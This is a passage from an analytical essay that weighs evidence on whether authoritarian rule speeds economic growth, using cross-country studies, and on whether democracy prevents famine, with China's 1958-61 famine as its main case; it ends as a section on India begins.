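Yarvin leaves out much of how Singapore works. Its government owns most of the land, decides who may buy the flats it builds and takes a large share of every wage for compulsory savings, so it is an odd model for people who want the state out of business. The UnHerd essay also describes a serious mistake. From the 1960s the government pressed people to have fewer children and punished large families with worse access to housing and schools. The policy worked so well that the government has spent decades trying in vain to reverse its effect, and the fertility rate is now 0.87 children per woman. But democratic South Korea's rate is even lower, so coercion cannot be the whole explanation. The essay is more convincing about the long wait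 for housing. A young lawyer who applied for a government flat soon after graduating in 2024 will be 30 before he can move in.

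## Growth in democracies and autocracies compared

Singapore's record cannot settle whether curbs on liberty speed growth, because nobody can observe how Singapore would have done with a free press and a strong opposition. Economists and political scientists have therefore compared many countries, and by the 1990s they had found little evidence that political rights affected growth. The American economist Robert Barro wrote in 1997 that "more political rights do not have an effect on growth". *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) quotes this line to dispute it. The political scientist Adam Przeworski had reviewed the evidence with a colleague in 1993 and found no clear answer. In 2000 he and three co-authors published a larger comparison, covering 1950 to 1990. It found that democracies and dictatorships with incomes below $3,000 a head grew at about the same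 rate, according to *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025), a review by Stanford University's Democracy Action Lab.

Przeworski's group also found that democracies rarely collapse in rich countries but often do in poor ones. This could explain why most rich countries are democracies even if democracy does nothing for growth. In the data that Acemoglu and colleagues used, GDP per head averaged $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 elsewhere, but that gap doesn't measure democracy's effect on income.

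Sen offered Botswana as a counterexample to the Lee thesis. It was one of the poorest countries in the world at independence in 1966, and it has held competitive elections ever since. Tudor (2025), a political scientist at Oxford, notes in *What Democracy Does . . . And Does Not Do* that Botswana has had the fastest-growing economy in Africa since the middle of the twentieth century. It has therefore outgrown Rwanda, the country that admirers of authoritarian growth in Africa usually cite. Botswana was also lucky, since prospectors found large diamond deposits soon after independence. One party governed until 2024, when it lost an election and gave up power, so investors had the continuity that Lee's defenders think only an autocracy can offer. Botswana shows that a poor country can grow fast with free elections, but one case can't establish how the average democracy performs, and the same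 limit applies to using Singapore as evidence about autocracies.

Lee's argument was mainly about Asia, where his defenders might expect discipline to work best. The political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen (2010), in *Investigating the Lee thesis*, tested it on more than 20 Asian countries and found that democracy had no significant average effect on growth. The dictatorships invested a larger share of their GDP, as Singapore did, but kept fewer young people in education after primary school. These two differences may roughly cancel out. With so few countries, the test could have missed a moderate effect, but it should have detected an advantage as large as Lee's admirers claim.

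### Countries before and after democratisation

Acemoglu and his co-authors Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson compared each country with itself before and after a change of regime. Comparing different countries can mislead, because countries such as Denmark and Chad differ in much besides their politics. The study's data cover 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. The researchers counted a country as democratic only if several independent sources did, and found 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it. Argentina, for example, became a democracy in 1973, lost it in a coup in 1976 and regained it in 1983.

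A before-and-after comparison has its own trap. Dictatorships tend to fall in bad times, and on average GDP per head dips in the years before a country democratises. A researcher who looks only at growth afterwards may credit democracy with an ordinary recovery, and one who looks only at the level of income may blame it for a slump that it inherited. The four economists therefore included each country's GDP in the previous four years in their equation. In simplified form it reads:

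log GDP per head this year = *b* × democracy + effect of GDP in the last four years + country constant + year constant

The variable Democracy is 1 for a democracy and 0 for any other regime. The country constant accounts for whatever stays the same about a country, such as its geography, and the year constant accounts for booms and slumps that affect all countries equally. In effect, the equation compares countries with similar recent economic histories, some of which democratised and some of which did not.

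The estimate of *b* was about 0.79 per cent. Roughly 96 per cent of any gain carries over into the next year, when democracy adds another 0.79 per cent, so the total gain rises towards a limit of 0.79 / (1 − 0.963), or about 21 per cent. After 25 years, a country that has democratised is about 17 per cent richer than it would otherwise have been, which works out at less than 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. The long-run gain could plausibly be anything from 7 to 35 per cent.

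Something the equation leaves out, such as a change in a country's prospects, could still cause both democracy and growth. To deal with this, the economists used an instrument, which is something that makes a country more or less likely to be democratic but has no other connection with its growth. If growth varies with the instrument, democracy must be the reason. Their instrument was the regional wave of democratisation. When neighbours with a similar political history democratise, a country becomes more likely to follow, whatever the state of its own economy. This method gave a gain of about 25 per cent after 25 years. A third method, which matched countries by how likely they were to democratise, gave 20 to 25 per cent.

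Lee argued that democracy works badly in poor countries, but Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign that its effect on growth was smaller there. The effect was larger where more people had been to secondary school, which gives some support to Lee's view that democracy needs an educated public. The gains seemed to come from more investment, schooling and health care, though the evidence on these causes was less clear.

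### How large is the gain?

Eberhardt (2019), a comment also titled *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, tested how far the result depended on particular observations by removing the countries with the shortest records and, separately, the latest years, which include the 2008 financial crisis. With several of the methods, the effect stopped being statistically significant (became too uncertain to rule out chance) after the removal of between 3 and 8 per cent of the more than 6,000 observations. With the basic before-and-after method, it lost significance only after the removal of 30 per cent or more. Any estimate becomes less certain with less data, so the loss of significance proves little by itself. But many of the estimates also shrank, some to less than 5 per cent, which is more worrying. They also became insignificant under another well-known classification of democracies.

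Eberhardt then used a method that allows the effects of democracy and of world events to differ between countries. The average gain from democracy was about 10 per cent, half the original figure, and it persisted when he removed large parts of the sample.

Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, relaxed similar assumptions, using the 148 countries in the same data with long enough records. They estimated a long-run gain of only 4 to 6 per cent, which was statistically weak or insignificant. Their estimates of the immediate effect of democracy, 0.9 to 1.5 per cent, were slightly larger than the original one. The studies differ mainly on how quickly an economy adjusts to its new level. In the original equation it closes about 4 per cent of the gap each year, so small gains build up for decades. Pesaran and Smith put this speed at 16 to 35 per cent, so most of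 the gain arrives within a decade. On their figures, democratisation gives a country a modest gain and leaves its later growth much as it was.

Other re-analyses fall on both sides of Eberhardt's figure. *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) corrected for known statistical biases and put the long-run gain at 25 to 26 per cent. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) took into account that countries often change their foreign partners when they change their regime. It found that the gain from democracy alone was close to zero at first, peaked at about 7 per cent after 11 years and then declined a little. These estimates of the long-run gain are all positive, ranging from 4 to 26 per cent, and the lower ones come from methods that assume less about how alike countries are. A gain of 5 to 10 per cent is therefore a better guess than 20 per cent.

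Tudor found 15 peer-reviewed studies from the past decade that covered most of the world over at least thirty years. Thirteen found that democracy had a clearly positive effect on growth, and the other two found that the effect depended on conditions such as strong institutions. *Impact of democracy on economic, human, and societal development* (Lindberg, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research since 2010 and also concluded that democracy improves growth, but found mixed or no effects on poverty, inequality, corruption and education. Democracy Action Lab, however, concluded that democracies generally have no built-in economic advantage but grow more steadily.

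These reviews draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, an earlier analysis that pooled results from 188 studies found that democracy had a positive average effect on growth, even after correcting for journals' preference for striking results. The effect often became insignificant once researchers held education constant. This is only weak evidence against such an effect, because democracy may raise growth partly by increasing schooling.

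### Slower growth in democracies since 2000

The most important result on Lee's side comes from *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita 2025), which found that more democratic countries grew more slowly between 2001 and 2019 and concluded that democracy was the cause. The paper measured democracy with an index that scores countries on free elections, free speech and freedom of association. Its central estimate is that one standard deviation more democracy, about the gap between Mexico and Denmark, lowered growth by 2.2 percentage points a year. Average growth in the period was 3.8 per cent, so an effect of this size would matter a great deal to a poor country.

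Narita used five instruments, all of them well known from earlier research and most of them rooted in colonial history:

- the death rate among Europeans in the colonies, since Europeans settled where they survived and built freer institutions there
- population density in the 1500s, since Europeans settled less in crowded places and ruled them by extracting what they could
- whether a country's law is British in origin
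- the share of people whose mother tongue is English or another major western European language
- which crops and minerals a country produces, since some of them encouraged slavery and others small farms.

The estimate was negative with every instrument, ranging from 1.0 point for language to 2.5 points for settler deaths. The language estimate was not statistically significant. Critics of the Lee thesis can hardly dismiss the method, because economists had used the same instruments to argue that good institutions make countries rich.

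But all five may affect growth by other routes. Malaria and yellow fever killed European settlers, and such diseases still make workers ill. Dense populations can help business by bringing customers and suppliers together. British law may protect investors whether or not a country holds elections, and a shared language helps trade. Minerals are especially doubtful for these years, because countries that mine copper gained directly from China's demand for it.

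Narita had a good reply to such problems. Disease should slow growth in autocracies and so hide some of the harm done by democracy, whereas dense population should exaggerate the harm, yet the two instruments produced similar estimates. The instruments also mostly passed a standard test of whether their estimates agree, but such a test can't detect an error that they all share. The countries that Europeans settled and shaped most differ from the rest in many ways, and anything that favoured the rest after 2000 would make democracy look harmful with every instrument. One such factor could be the tendency of poor countries to catch up with rich ones, which became stronger around that time. When Narita allowed for income per head at the start of the period, the estimate with all the instruments together stayed at 2.1 points, so catching up is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

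The result depends more on how much weight China gets. Narita weighted countries by the size of their economies, so China and the United States dominate the main estimate. When he counted every country equally, the effect fell to about 1.2 points. When he left those two countries out, the combined estimate fell from 2.1 points to 1.4, or to 0.9 with adjustments for climate, population density and age, an estimate too uncertain to rule out chance. Adding controls for continents also halved the effect. Giving countries equal weight seems better for finding out how politics affects a country's growth, and it makes the harm about half as large as the headline figure. Even a loss of 1.2 points a year would leave an economy about a fifth smaller after 19 years.

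The same instruments gave weaker and mostly uncertain estimates for 1981 to 2000. If Narita is right, democracy began to hurt growth around the turn of the century. He attributes this to democracies moving further towards populism and protectionism, which hurt their trade and investment. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the Lee thesis, which attributes slow growth to a permanent lack of discipline in democracies. It also suggests a remedy, since a democracy can lower its tariffs without repressing its opposition. Narita does not recommend autocracy. He found that democracy also slowed the growth of carbon emissions and of the share of income going to the richest 1 per cent, so democracies may have given up some growth in pursuit of other aims.

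Narita also asked a slightly different question from Acemoglu and colleagues. He measured whether countries that were already more democratic in 2000 grew more slowly afterwards. His attempt to measure the effect of becoming more democratic was inconclusive. A government considering curbs on liberty needs to know the effect of change, and there is some evidence on this from the same period. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2025), in *Democracy in Decline*, counted 54 collapses of democracy between 1999 and 2023. Tudor estimates that such a breakdown lowers income per head by an average of 1.5 to 2 per cent at first, and by 4 to 6 per cent after two decades of autocratic rule.

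### Misreported growth

Most of these studies rely on GDP figures that governments publish, and a government that can silence its statisticians can also exaggerate its growth. Researchers have checked the official figures against satellite images of the earth at night, which governments can't edit. As an economy grows, people light more streets, shops and factories. If two countries become brighter at the same rate but one reports much faster growth, its figures are suspect. Tudor reports that Christopher Magee and John Doces used this method and found that dictatorships overstate their annual growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The economist Luis Martinez has also used night-time lights to argue that autocracies exaggerate their growth.

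An overstatement of one percentage point a year is larger than the benefit of democracy that Acemoglu and colleagues estimated. It also distorts before-and-after comparisons, because measured growth falls when a new democratic government stops inflating the figures, even if actual growth has not changed. Studies based on official GDP therefore probably underestimate democracy's effect on growth.

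Misreporting does not explain Narita's result. He repeated his analysis using Martinez's data on the growth of night-time light between 2001 and 2013 instead of GDP. One standard deviation more democracy lowered the growth of light by 2.3 points a year. This result holds up well when every country counts equally, but without China and the United States, the estimate with all the instruments falls from 2.0 points to 0.5 and is no longer significant. Light is also an imperfect measure because it grows quickly where a government is bringing electricity to villages for the first time and slowly in rich countries that are already bright.

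### Why success stories mislead

Tudor writes that in every decade since the 1960s, autocracies have been over-represented among both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing economies. They have more sudden growth accelerations and more collapses than democracies. This wide variation in growth is one of the best-established findings in the field, and it helps explain why the Lee thesis persuades so many people.

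An invented example shows how. Suppose that democracies and autocracies both grow by 2 per cent a year on average, and that growth rates in each group follow a bell curve. The standard deviation is 1.5 points for democracies and 3 points for autocracies, so the autocracies are twice as spread out. The shares of each group with very good and very bad growth are then:

| Annual growth (invented figures) | Democracies | Autocracies |
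|---|---|---|
| Above 6.5% | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| Below zero | 9% | 25% |
| Below −2.5% | 0.13% | 6.7% |

Growth of 6.5 per cent a year is three standard deviations above the average for a democracy, but only one and a half for an autocracy. In a world with 1,000 countries of each kind, about 67 autocracies and one democracy would grow that fast. A country that became an autocracy would have only a 6.7 per cent chance of doing so, and an equal chance of shrinking by more than 2.5 per cent a year. Over 25 years, growing at 6.5 per cent would make it almost five times as rich, while shrinking at 2.5 per cent would cut its income nearly in half. Anyone who studied only the fast-growing countries would miss that risk. They would find that 98 per cent of these countries were autocracies and might conclude that fast growth requires authoritarian rule.

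The fastest-growing countries would be mostly autocracies even if autocracy reduced growth on average. If the autocracies in the example averaged only 1.5 per cent growth, 4.8 per cent of them would still grow faster than 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.13 per cent of the democracies. A list of economic miracles therefore can't show whether autocracy helps the typical country, because it leaves out the failures.

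Actual growth rates do not follow a bell curve, and few countries keep the same rate for 25 years. But growth varies more widely under autocracy because an autocrat can push through a ruinous policy as easily as an unpopular reform. The Loop's *Playing the long game*, a short essay on this research, adds that the economy may change course whenever the leader does, and that advisers may be too frightened to voice an original or controversial idea. Elections and a free press make it harder for a democracy to do anything drastic, which probably prevents some economic miracles as well as some disasters. A rich country might accept the greater risk that comes with autocracy, but in a country where many people are already hungry, bad economic outcomes cause deaths.

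### Party rule, personal rule and hybrid regimes

A defender of Lee can reply that nobody recommends the average autocracy. Lee ran a disciplined party, and his Singapore had little in common with a country run for the benefit of one man's family. Research by Christopher Blattman, Scott Gehlbach and Zeyang Yu in 2025, summarised by Democracy Action Lab, supports this distinction. Autocracies where one person rules with few constraints grow about one percentage point a year more slowly than democracies, while those with strong institutions, such as an organised ruling party, grow about as fast as democracies.

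This counters the charge that well-organised autocracies are bad for growth, but it does not show that they do better than democracies. It also suggests that limits on the ruler are what help an autocracy. And a country cannot simply decide to have a disciplined ruling party. Tudor points out that Rwanda's emerged from the 1994 genocide. Poor democracies also vary. Between 1980 and 2005, those with strong institutions for holding officials to account grew by 2.3 per cent a year per head, and those with weak ones by 0.99 per cent. Reformers in a landlord-dominated democracy of the kind Lee described could therefore try to strengthen its courts and auditors before giving up on elections.

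Many countries are what political scientists call hybrid regimes, neither full democracies nor full autocracies. They hold elections but tilt the contest, for instance by harassing the opposition or controlling the press. *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) extended the method of Acemoglu and colleagues to cover these regimes and found that they have the lowest incomes, which gives the relationship the U shape in the title. Narita notes that Barro and a colleague had found the opposite shape in data for 1965 to 1994, with the fastest growth at middling levels of democracy. The studies used different methods and years, but their opposite results are a reason not to rely heavily on either shape.

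If Campos and colleagues are right, an autocracy that opens up halfway and then stops may lose income, which gives a cautious ruler an excuse not to begin. A democracy that curbs its press and opposition for the sake of development would be moving towards the same halfway position, which is the worst one. Singapore, with its real elections and restricted opposition, looks more like a hybrid than like China, so on this evidence its success is even more exceptional among hybrids than it would be among autocracies.

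The order of reforms may matter as well. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini found in 2006 that countries which opened their economies before they democratised tended to grow faster afterwards. This is the closest the cross-country research comes to supporting Lee's sequence of development first and democracy later. But their finding is about the timing of economic reform, and a country can open its economy early without political repression.

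### The effectiveness premise after these studies

If democracies and autocracies grow equally fast, the effectiveness premise fails. Przeworski's and Knutsen's findings are therefore enough for Sen's argument. He does not need to show that democracy makes countries richer, though it probably did so modestly in the second half of the twentieth century. Narita's result is the one serious obstacle. It leaves the question open for the years since 2000, but the estimate shrinks so much when two countries are left out that it is a weak basis for taking away anyone's freedom.

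The studies also measure whole systems of government, so they cannot show whether a particular curb, such as a ban on strikes during an emergency, helped a particular country. Some curbs may well have done so. A defender of Lee might therefore rely on Gilson's claim about the handful of autocrats who cared more about growth than about enriching themselves. The averages do not refute this claim, because they also include corrupt and incompetent autocrats. But the effectiveness premise then depends on the motive premise, and the wide spread of results among autocracies suggests that people would often misjudge their rulers.

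## China's famine of 1958–61

Average growth rates give little idea of the worst an autocracy can do. Between 1958 and 1961, tens of millions of Chinese villagers died in the deadliest famine on record. This is the most important case for Sen's claim that elections and a free press prevent famine. China's rulers faced no opposition party and no independent newspapers, and they kept taking grain from starving villages for two years.

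### From the Great Leap Forward to hunger

In November 1957 Mao Zedong, leader of the Chinese Communist Party, declared that China would overtake Britain in fifteen years. He launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to achieve this. The government organised farmers into huge communes, and some 41 million people, about a fifth of the agricultural workforce, left farming within a year for steelmaking and other industry. Mao made Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, senior colleagues who wanted a slower pace, confess their mistake openly, and the party removed cautious provincial leaders.

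Villagers now ate in communal kitchens. The New Statesman (2012) recounts that they handed over their stoves, pots and stored food, and that some communes had eaten all their grain by the end of 1958 because they expected the state to send more. The state had also banned private trade in grain and stopped peasants from moving elsewhere, so villagers whose kitchen ran out had no other way to get food.

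Local officials competed to please Mao by reporting record harvests, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan reported a wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September a rice yield reported from Guangdong had reached about 450 tonnes per hectare, though even very good rice land yields only about 10. In *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) compared reported and actual harvests for 1958 in 22 provinces and found exaggeration in every one. Shandong reported 50 million tonnes but had harvested 12 million. Sichuan reported double its actual harvest, and Jilin, which exaggerated least, added 13 per cent.

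The central government knew that the provinces exaggerated their harvests, but not by how much. In November 1958 the vice premier in charge of agriculture told Mao that, after allowing for exaggeration, the national harvest was about 425 million tonnes, and at worst 375 million. Statisticians later put the harvest at 200 million.

Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with the surplus. They cut the area sown with grain from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959, and raised net grain exports to 4.2 million tonnes, the highest level of the 1950s and 1960s. The 1959 harvest was 15 per cent smaller than the one before, yet the state took more grain from the villages. It took 39.7 per cent of the crop, according to *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (Bernstein 2013), a review of a collection of party documents. Even after selling some of this back to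 villages, the state kept a record 28 per cent of the crop.

Villages ran out of stored food in early 1960, and more people died that spring than at any other time in the famine. The government began to relax its policies in the summer, letting households cook for themselves and grow sweet potatoes for their own use. It organised large-scale relief only in 1961, when it imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain, took less from the villages and sent millions of workers back to farming. Fan and colleagues estimate about 1 million famine deaths in 1958, 4.1 million in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961.

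### How many people died

These yearly figures add up to about 17 million deaths, near the low end of estimates, which range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Researchers have to estimate how many people died in total and then subtract the number who would have died anyway. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the estimated famine toll by about 650,000 deaths a year, or nearly 2 million over three years.

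The historian Frank Dikötter gave the highest estimate, at least 45 million deaths, in a 2010 book based on party archives. He assumed a normal death rate of 10 per thousand. In *Great Leap into Famine*, a review of the book, the economic historian Ó Gráda (2011) calls this rate implausibly low, because it had been about 25 per thousand less than a decade earlier. If the normal rate was 15 per thousand, about 10 million of the deaths Dikötter attributed to the famine in its three worst years would have happened without it.

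Dikötter also started from another scholar's estimate of 32.5 million deaths, based on local gazetteers, and raised it because the figures in the archives differed. He counts a longer period too, dating the famine in *Key Arguments* from early 1958 to late 1962, while the Chinese government's official dates are 1959 to 1961. Specialist demographers had estimated between 18 and 32.5 million deaths, and Ó Gráda's objections are a good reason to prefer their range.

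### Why grain-rich provinces suffered most

China produced enough food in 1959 to keep its people alive, according to Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*. They converted harvests into calories for 19 provinces with 77 per cent of the population, and found that the 1959 harvest came to 2,421 calories per person per day. They estimated that an average person, counting children and the old, needed 804 calories to stay alive, about a third of the harvest, and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth. Even after the state had taken its share, the villages kept 2,329 calories per head.

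The survival figure of 804 is low, and Ó Gráda warns that the margin would be much narrower if the official harvest figures are still exaggerated or refer to unhusked grain. But the villages' average was also well above the more generous standard. Unless the corrected figures are badly wrong, rural China as a whole had enough grain to prevent mass starvation, and people starved because some villages kept far less than others.

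Meng and colleagues then looked at where the deaths occurred. Because officials had falsified harvest figures, they estimated each province's harvest from its weather, soil, land and population, using the relationship between these and output in years outside the Great Leap. During the famine, provinces with more grain per head had higher death rates, which was not the case in ordinary years. Ten per cent more grain per head was associated with 1 to 1.4 per cent more deaths the following year. They found the same pattern across 511 counties in the 1990 census, with fewer survivors born around the time of the famine in places where growing conditions had been good.

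The way the state took grain could explain this. The state aimed to take nearly all the grain villagers did not need, and it fixed each region's quota in advance, usually based on harvests from two or more years before. Meng and colleagues illustrate the result with an invented country of two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tonnes of food to survive. One year in five is bad, and the harvest then falls by a fifth everywhere. The expected harvest is 240 tonnes in region A and 163 in region B, and the government sets the quotas so that each of the three places can expect to eat 134 tonnes.

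| Tonnes of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives about 134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a bad year region A starves, although it grows more food than region B and the total harvest of 336 tonnes would give each place 112. Under such a rule,

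food left in a region = planned ration − (expected harvest − actual harvest)

The difference in brackets, which the study calls the production gap, is usually largest where harvests are normally largest. A fifth of A's harvest is 50 tonnes, and a fifth of B's is 34. If the government adjusted the quotas after the harvest, the gap would disappear.

A fixed quota can cause a famine even when, as in this example, all officials are honest, though exaggeration makes things worse by raising the expected harvest. Meng and colleagues compared death rates with production gaps from 1954 to 1964 and calculated that the quota system explains 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. The government kept the system after the famine but reduced the share of the harvest it took from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965, and China had no more famines.

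Ó Gráda wrote that the famine was worst in the poorest regions, which seems to contradict this study. But both findings may be right, because a farming province can grow a lot of grain and still have very low incomes.

### What officials did with the grain

Fan and colleagues doubt that the quota system was this rigid. When the Yangtze flooded in 1954, the government cut Hubei province's grain quota from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent in another 0.45 million. It also helped flooded provinces in 1956. From 1954 to 1962, provinces with poor harvests generally gave up less grain, except in 1959 and 1960. Fan and colleagues concluded that the central government could adjust quotas when it knew about a bad harvest, but that false reports kept it from knowing in those two years.

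Fan and colleagues inferred what officials believed in 1959 from two kinds of decision, since there is now no direct way to find out. The central government decided how much grain each province had to send away. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the rest to sell back to villages that had run short. The researchers compared both decisions with the size of each province's harvest loss, using data for 1954 to 1966 and allowing for differences in population, rainfall and total procurement. The table shows how much each amount changed for every tonne that a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average.

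| Year | Reduction in grain sent out of the province (tonnes) | Extra grain sold back to villages (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 1959 | no clear reduction | 0.15 |
| 1960 | no clear reduction | 0.11 |
| 1961 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Provincial officials were therefore sending grain to hungry villages in 1959, two years before the central government responded systematically. The timing was similar whether the researchers measured the famine by death rates, by the number of survivors or by child deaths that women recalled in a 1988 survey.

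Officials hid what they knew. Xue Muqiao, the head of the national statistics bureau, advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their local leaders but to keep the real figures in case the central government asked for them later. In Guizhou, a county party secretary had the police withhold 100 letters of complaint. In one of them, a propaganda official wrote to Mao about false reports and mass starvation. His superiors humiliated him in public and sent him to do hard labour.

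The study's evidence that false reports led to deaths is indirect. It shows that the central government took too much grain and sent no systematic relief while officials were exaggerating. But the provinces that exaggerated most were not always those that suffered most. Guizhou, one of the three worst-hit provinces, exaggerated by 71 per cent, while Guangdong, which was not among the nine worst, exaggerated by 192 per cent. The exaggerations may have done most of their harm nationally, by persuading Mao that China could plant less and export more. The study also assumes that the central government would have helped if it had known, which historians of Mao dispute.

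### Mao and the Lushan meeting

Sen argues that without a free press, rulers may not know that people are starving, and that they may face no political consequences for the famine if there are no elections.

Mao had plenty of warning before the famine's worst year. In April 1958 the party's central office circulated a report of acute food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. That October Mao expressed concern that 40,000 people had starved to death in Yunnan. In *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), the political scientist Thomas Bernstein shows that Mao strongly condemned the exhaustion and hunger in the communes late that year. Mao also recognised that officials' fear of being called "rightists" was a major cause. In the spring of 1959 he worried that 25 million people were at risk of starvation.

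Mao's remarks at a party conference in Shanghai that March are the most disputed evidence. He said that peasants would not rebel if the state took no more than a third of the grain, and that when food was short it was better to "let half the people die" so that the rest could eat their fill. Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, cites these remarks as proof that Mao knew about the horror and still demanded more grain. Bernstein thinks that Mao was exaggerating for effect, as he did when he spoke casually of losing half the population in a nuclear war, but that his words may have encouraged subordinates to let people die. Mao's concern about the deaths in Yunnan supports Bernstein's reading.

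In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, where Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a letter criticising the Great Leap and the false harvest reports. The letter did not mention famine, but it gave Mao a reason to lower the autumn quotas, which were still months away. Mao instead purged Peng and began a new campaign against rightists. The party labelled 3.65 million officials as rightists, and admitted in 1961 that 70 per cent of them had not deserved it.

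The campaign destroyed what honest reporting was left. Officials who had lied about the harvest now had to find grain that did not exist, so they accused villagers of hiding it. One commune secretary in Sichuan announced that any official who did not join the beatings was a rightist. Between 20 and 50 per cent of the people in that commune's villages died.

By 1960 Mao may have known little about the scale of the deaths. He appeared shaken that October by a report that 1.05 million people, 14 per cent of the population, had died of hunger and violence in the prefecture of Xinyang. He asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, his deputy, understood how bad things were only after a long visit to his native Hunan in early 1961. Ó Gráda calls this culpable ignorance and distinguishes it from knowingly starving millions. Zhou (2016) is harsher, using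 the archives in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* to argue that the Leap's failure was soon evident and that those responsible purposely ignored it.

In the summer of 1959, the lack of any penalty for Mao mattered more than a lack of information. He already knew that the Great Leap could starve people and why officials hid the starvation, but he revived the campaign anyway. Peng had no newspaper or opposition party to take up his criticism, and the peasants, about four fifths of the population, could not vote Mao out. Mao's power to punish critics then caused much of the ignorance that followed.

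But ignorance probably made the famine last longer. Mao and his colleagues accepted in late 1960 that it was happening. They faced no more danger from voters than before, yet they sent relief, and deaths fell by almost four fifths within a year. Fan and colleagues point out that villages kept less grain on average in 1961 than in any of the previous three years, so a better harvest cannot explain the fall. If the leaders had learned the truth a year earlier and acted on it, millions of people might have lived.

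Mao did lose standing within the party, but too late to prevent the famine deaths. At a meeting of seven thousand officials in 1962, he faced unprecedented criticism, and Liu largely pushed him aside. The setback did not last, and in 1966 Mao started the Cultural Revolution, partly to remove Liu from power.

### Other explanations

The Chinese government blamed the weather. Several weather stations did record exceptional drought or rain in these years, but Ó Gráda finds too little extreme weather to explain why some regions lost so much more of their harvest than others. Bramall's *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* (2011) also gives the weather only a minor role in that province. He accepts that the leadership's zeal contributed significantly to the deaths, but rejects the view that Mao and the other leaders alone were to blame.

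Poverty matters more, because a richer country could have survived the same mistakes with far fewer deaths. On one set of estimates, China had the lowest income per head among about 60 to 70 countries in the 1950s, and it had often suffered famine before the communists came to power. But poverty does not explain why the government exported grain. The net exports of 1959 could have fed about 22 million people for a year at the more generous of Meng and colleagues' two standards.

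Communes also gave people less reason to farm well, since by the end of the 1950s people earned nothing extra for working harder. This and the loss of workers to industry probably help explain why the harvest fell. But if Meng and colleagues are right about the food supply, the smaller harvest did not have to cause mass death.

Ideology is harder to separate from Sen's explanation. Meng and colleagues measured each province's enthusiasm for the Great Leap by factors such as steel production, use of communal kitchens and the size of earlier purges. An index of these factors explained almost none of the differences in death rates between provinces. This counts against the idea that the most fanatical provinces suffered most, but it reveals little about the effect of Mao's own beliefs, because his policies applied to the whole country.

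The ambitions of provincial leaders had a clearer effect. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who hoped for promotion. The alternates took more grain, and their provinces had about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. Political rank alone explained about 17 per cent of the excess death rate. Provincial leaders had strong incentives, but these came from the party. In a democracy, the people they were starving would also have had some power over their careers.

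Central planning is the most serious rival to Sen's explanation. More than 60 per cent of the twentieth century's famine deaths occurred in centrally planned economies, which lacked free grain markets as well as free elections. In a free market, the price of grain rises when it is scarce, so a government can see a shortage without relying on officials' reports. A dictator who left farmers and traders alone would have had that warning, and he would not have been taking nearly 40 per cent of the crop. China's famine therefore can't show by itself that every country without elections is at risk. But China had much the same planning system in 1954, when it helped flooded provinces, and after 1962, when it had no famine. Planning made the disaster possible, but a bad harvest became mass starvation only because of the Great Leap and Mao's refusal to hear criticism of it.

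### Would better reporting have been enough?

The responses of 1954 and 1961 suggest that an autocracy with accurate reports could have avoided most of these deaths. But accurate reports cannot save people whom a ruler is willing to starve. The Soviet Union had the all-seeing secret police that, as Ó Gráda notes, China lacked, and its government still took so much grain in 1932–33 that up to 6.5 million people died. Some historians believe Stalin used the famine to punish Ukraine and peasants who resisted collective farming.

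Accurate reports are also hard to get when the government uses them to decide how much to take. Chinese officials had often understated harvests to keep grain for their villages, and overstated them when they wanted promotion. Superiors could easily mistake an honest report of a bad harvest for another attempt to hide grain. The central government had one good reason to fix quotas in advance, since neither kind of lie could then change the current year's quota, but fixed quotas also caused the starvation in region A in the example. A free press would have helped, because readers would have had less reason to suspect reporters of wanting to keep a village's grain.

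A government could now measure harvests by satellite or use AI to check its officials' figures, but its leaders would still have to accept bad news. In 1959 the provincial statistics offices may well have had better figures in their own files. Mao had recognised in 1958 that pressure on officials was causing the abuses, but he increased that pressure after the Lushan conference.

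## India after independence: famine and hunger

India is Sen's main evidence that democracy prevents famine. In 1943, under British rule, a famine killed about 3 million people in Bengal. Since independence in 1947, India has had severe droughts, floods and widespread poverty, but no famine on the scale of Bengal's, let alone China's.

### What Sen claims

Sen worded his claim carefully, and each of its qualifiers excludes some cases. He wrote that "no substantial famine has ever occurred" in an independent and democratic country "with a relatively free press".

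- A famine involves "acute starvation and a sharp increase in mortality", in a definition by Sen and the economist Jean Dreze that the United Nations (2008) quotes. Chronic hunger, in which people eat too little year after year, is a separate problem. Sen sets no number of deaths at which a famine becomes substantial.
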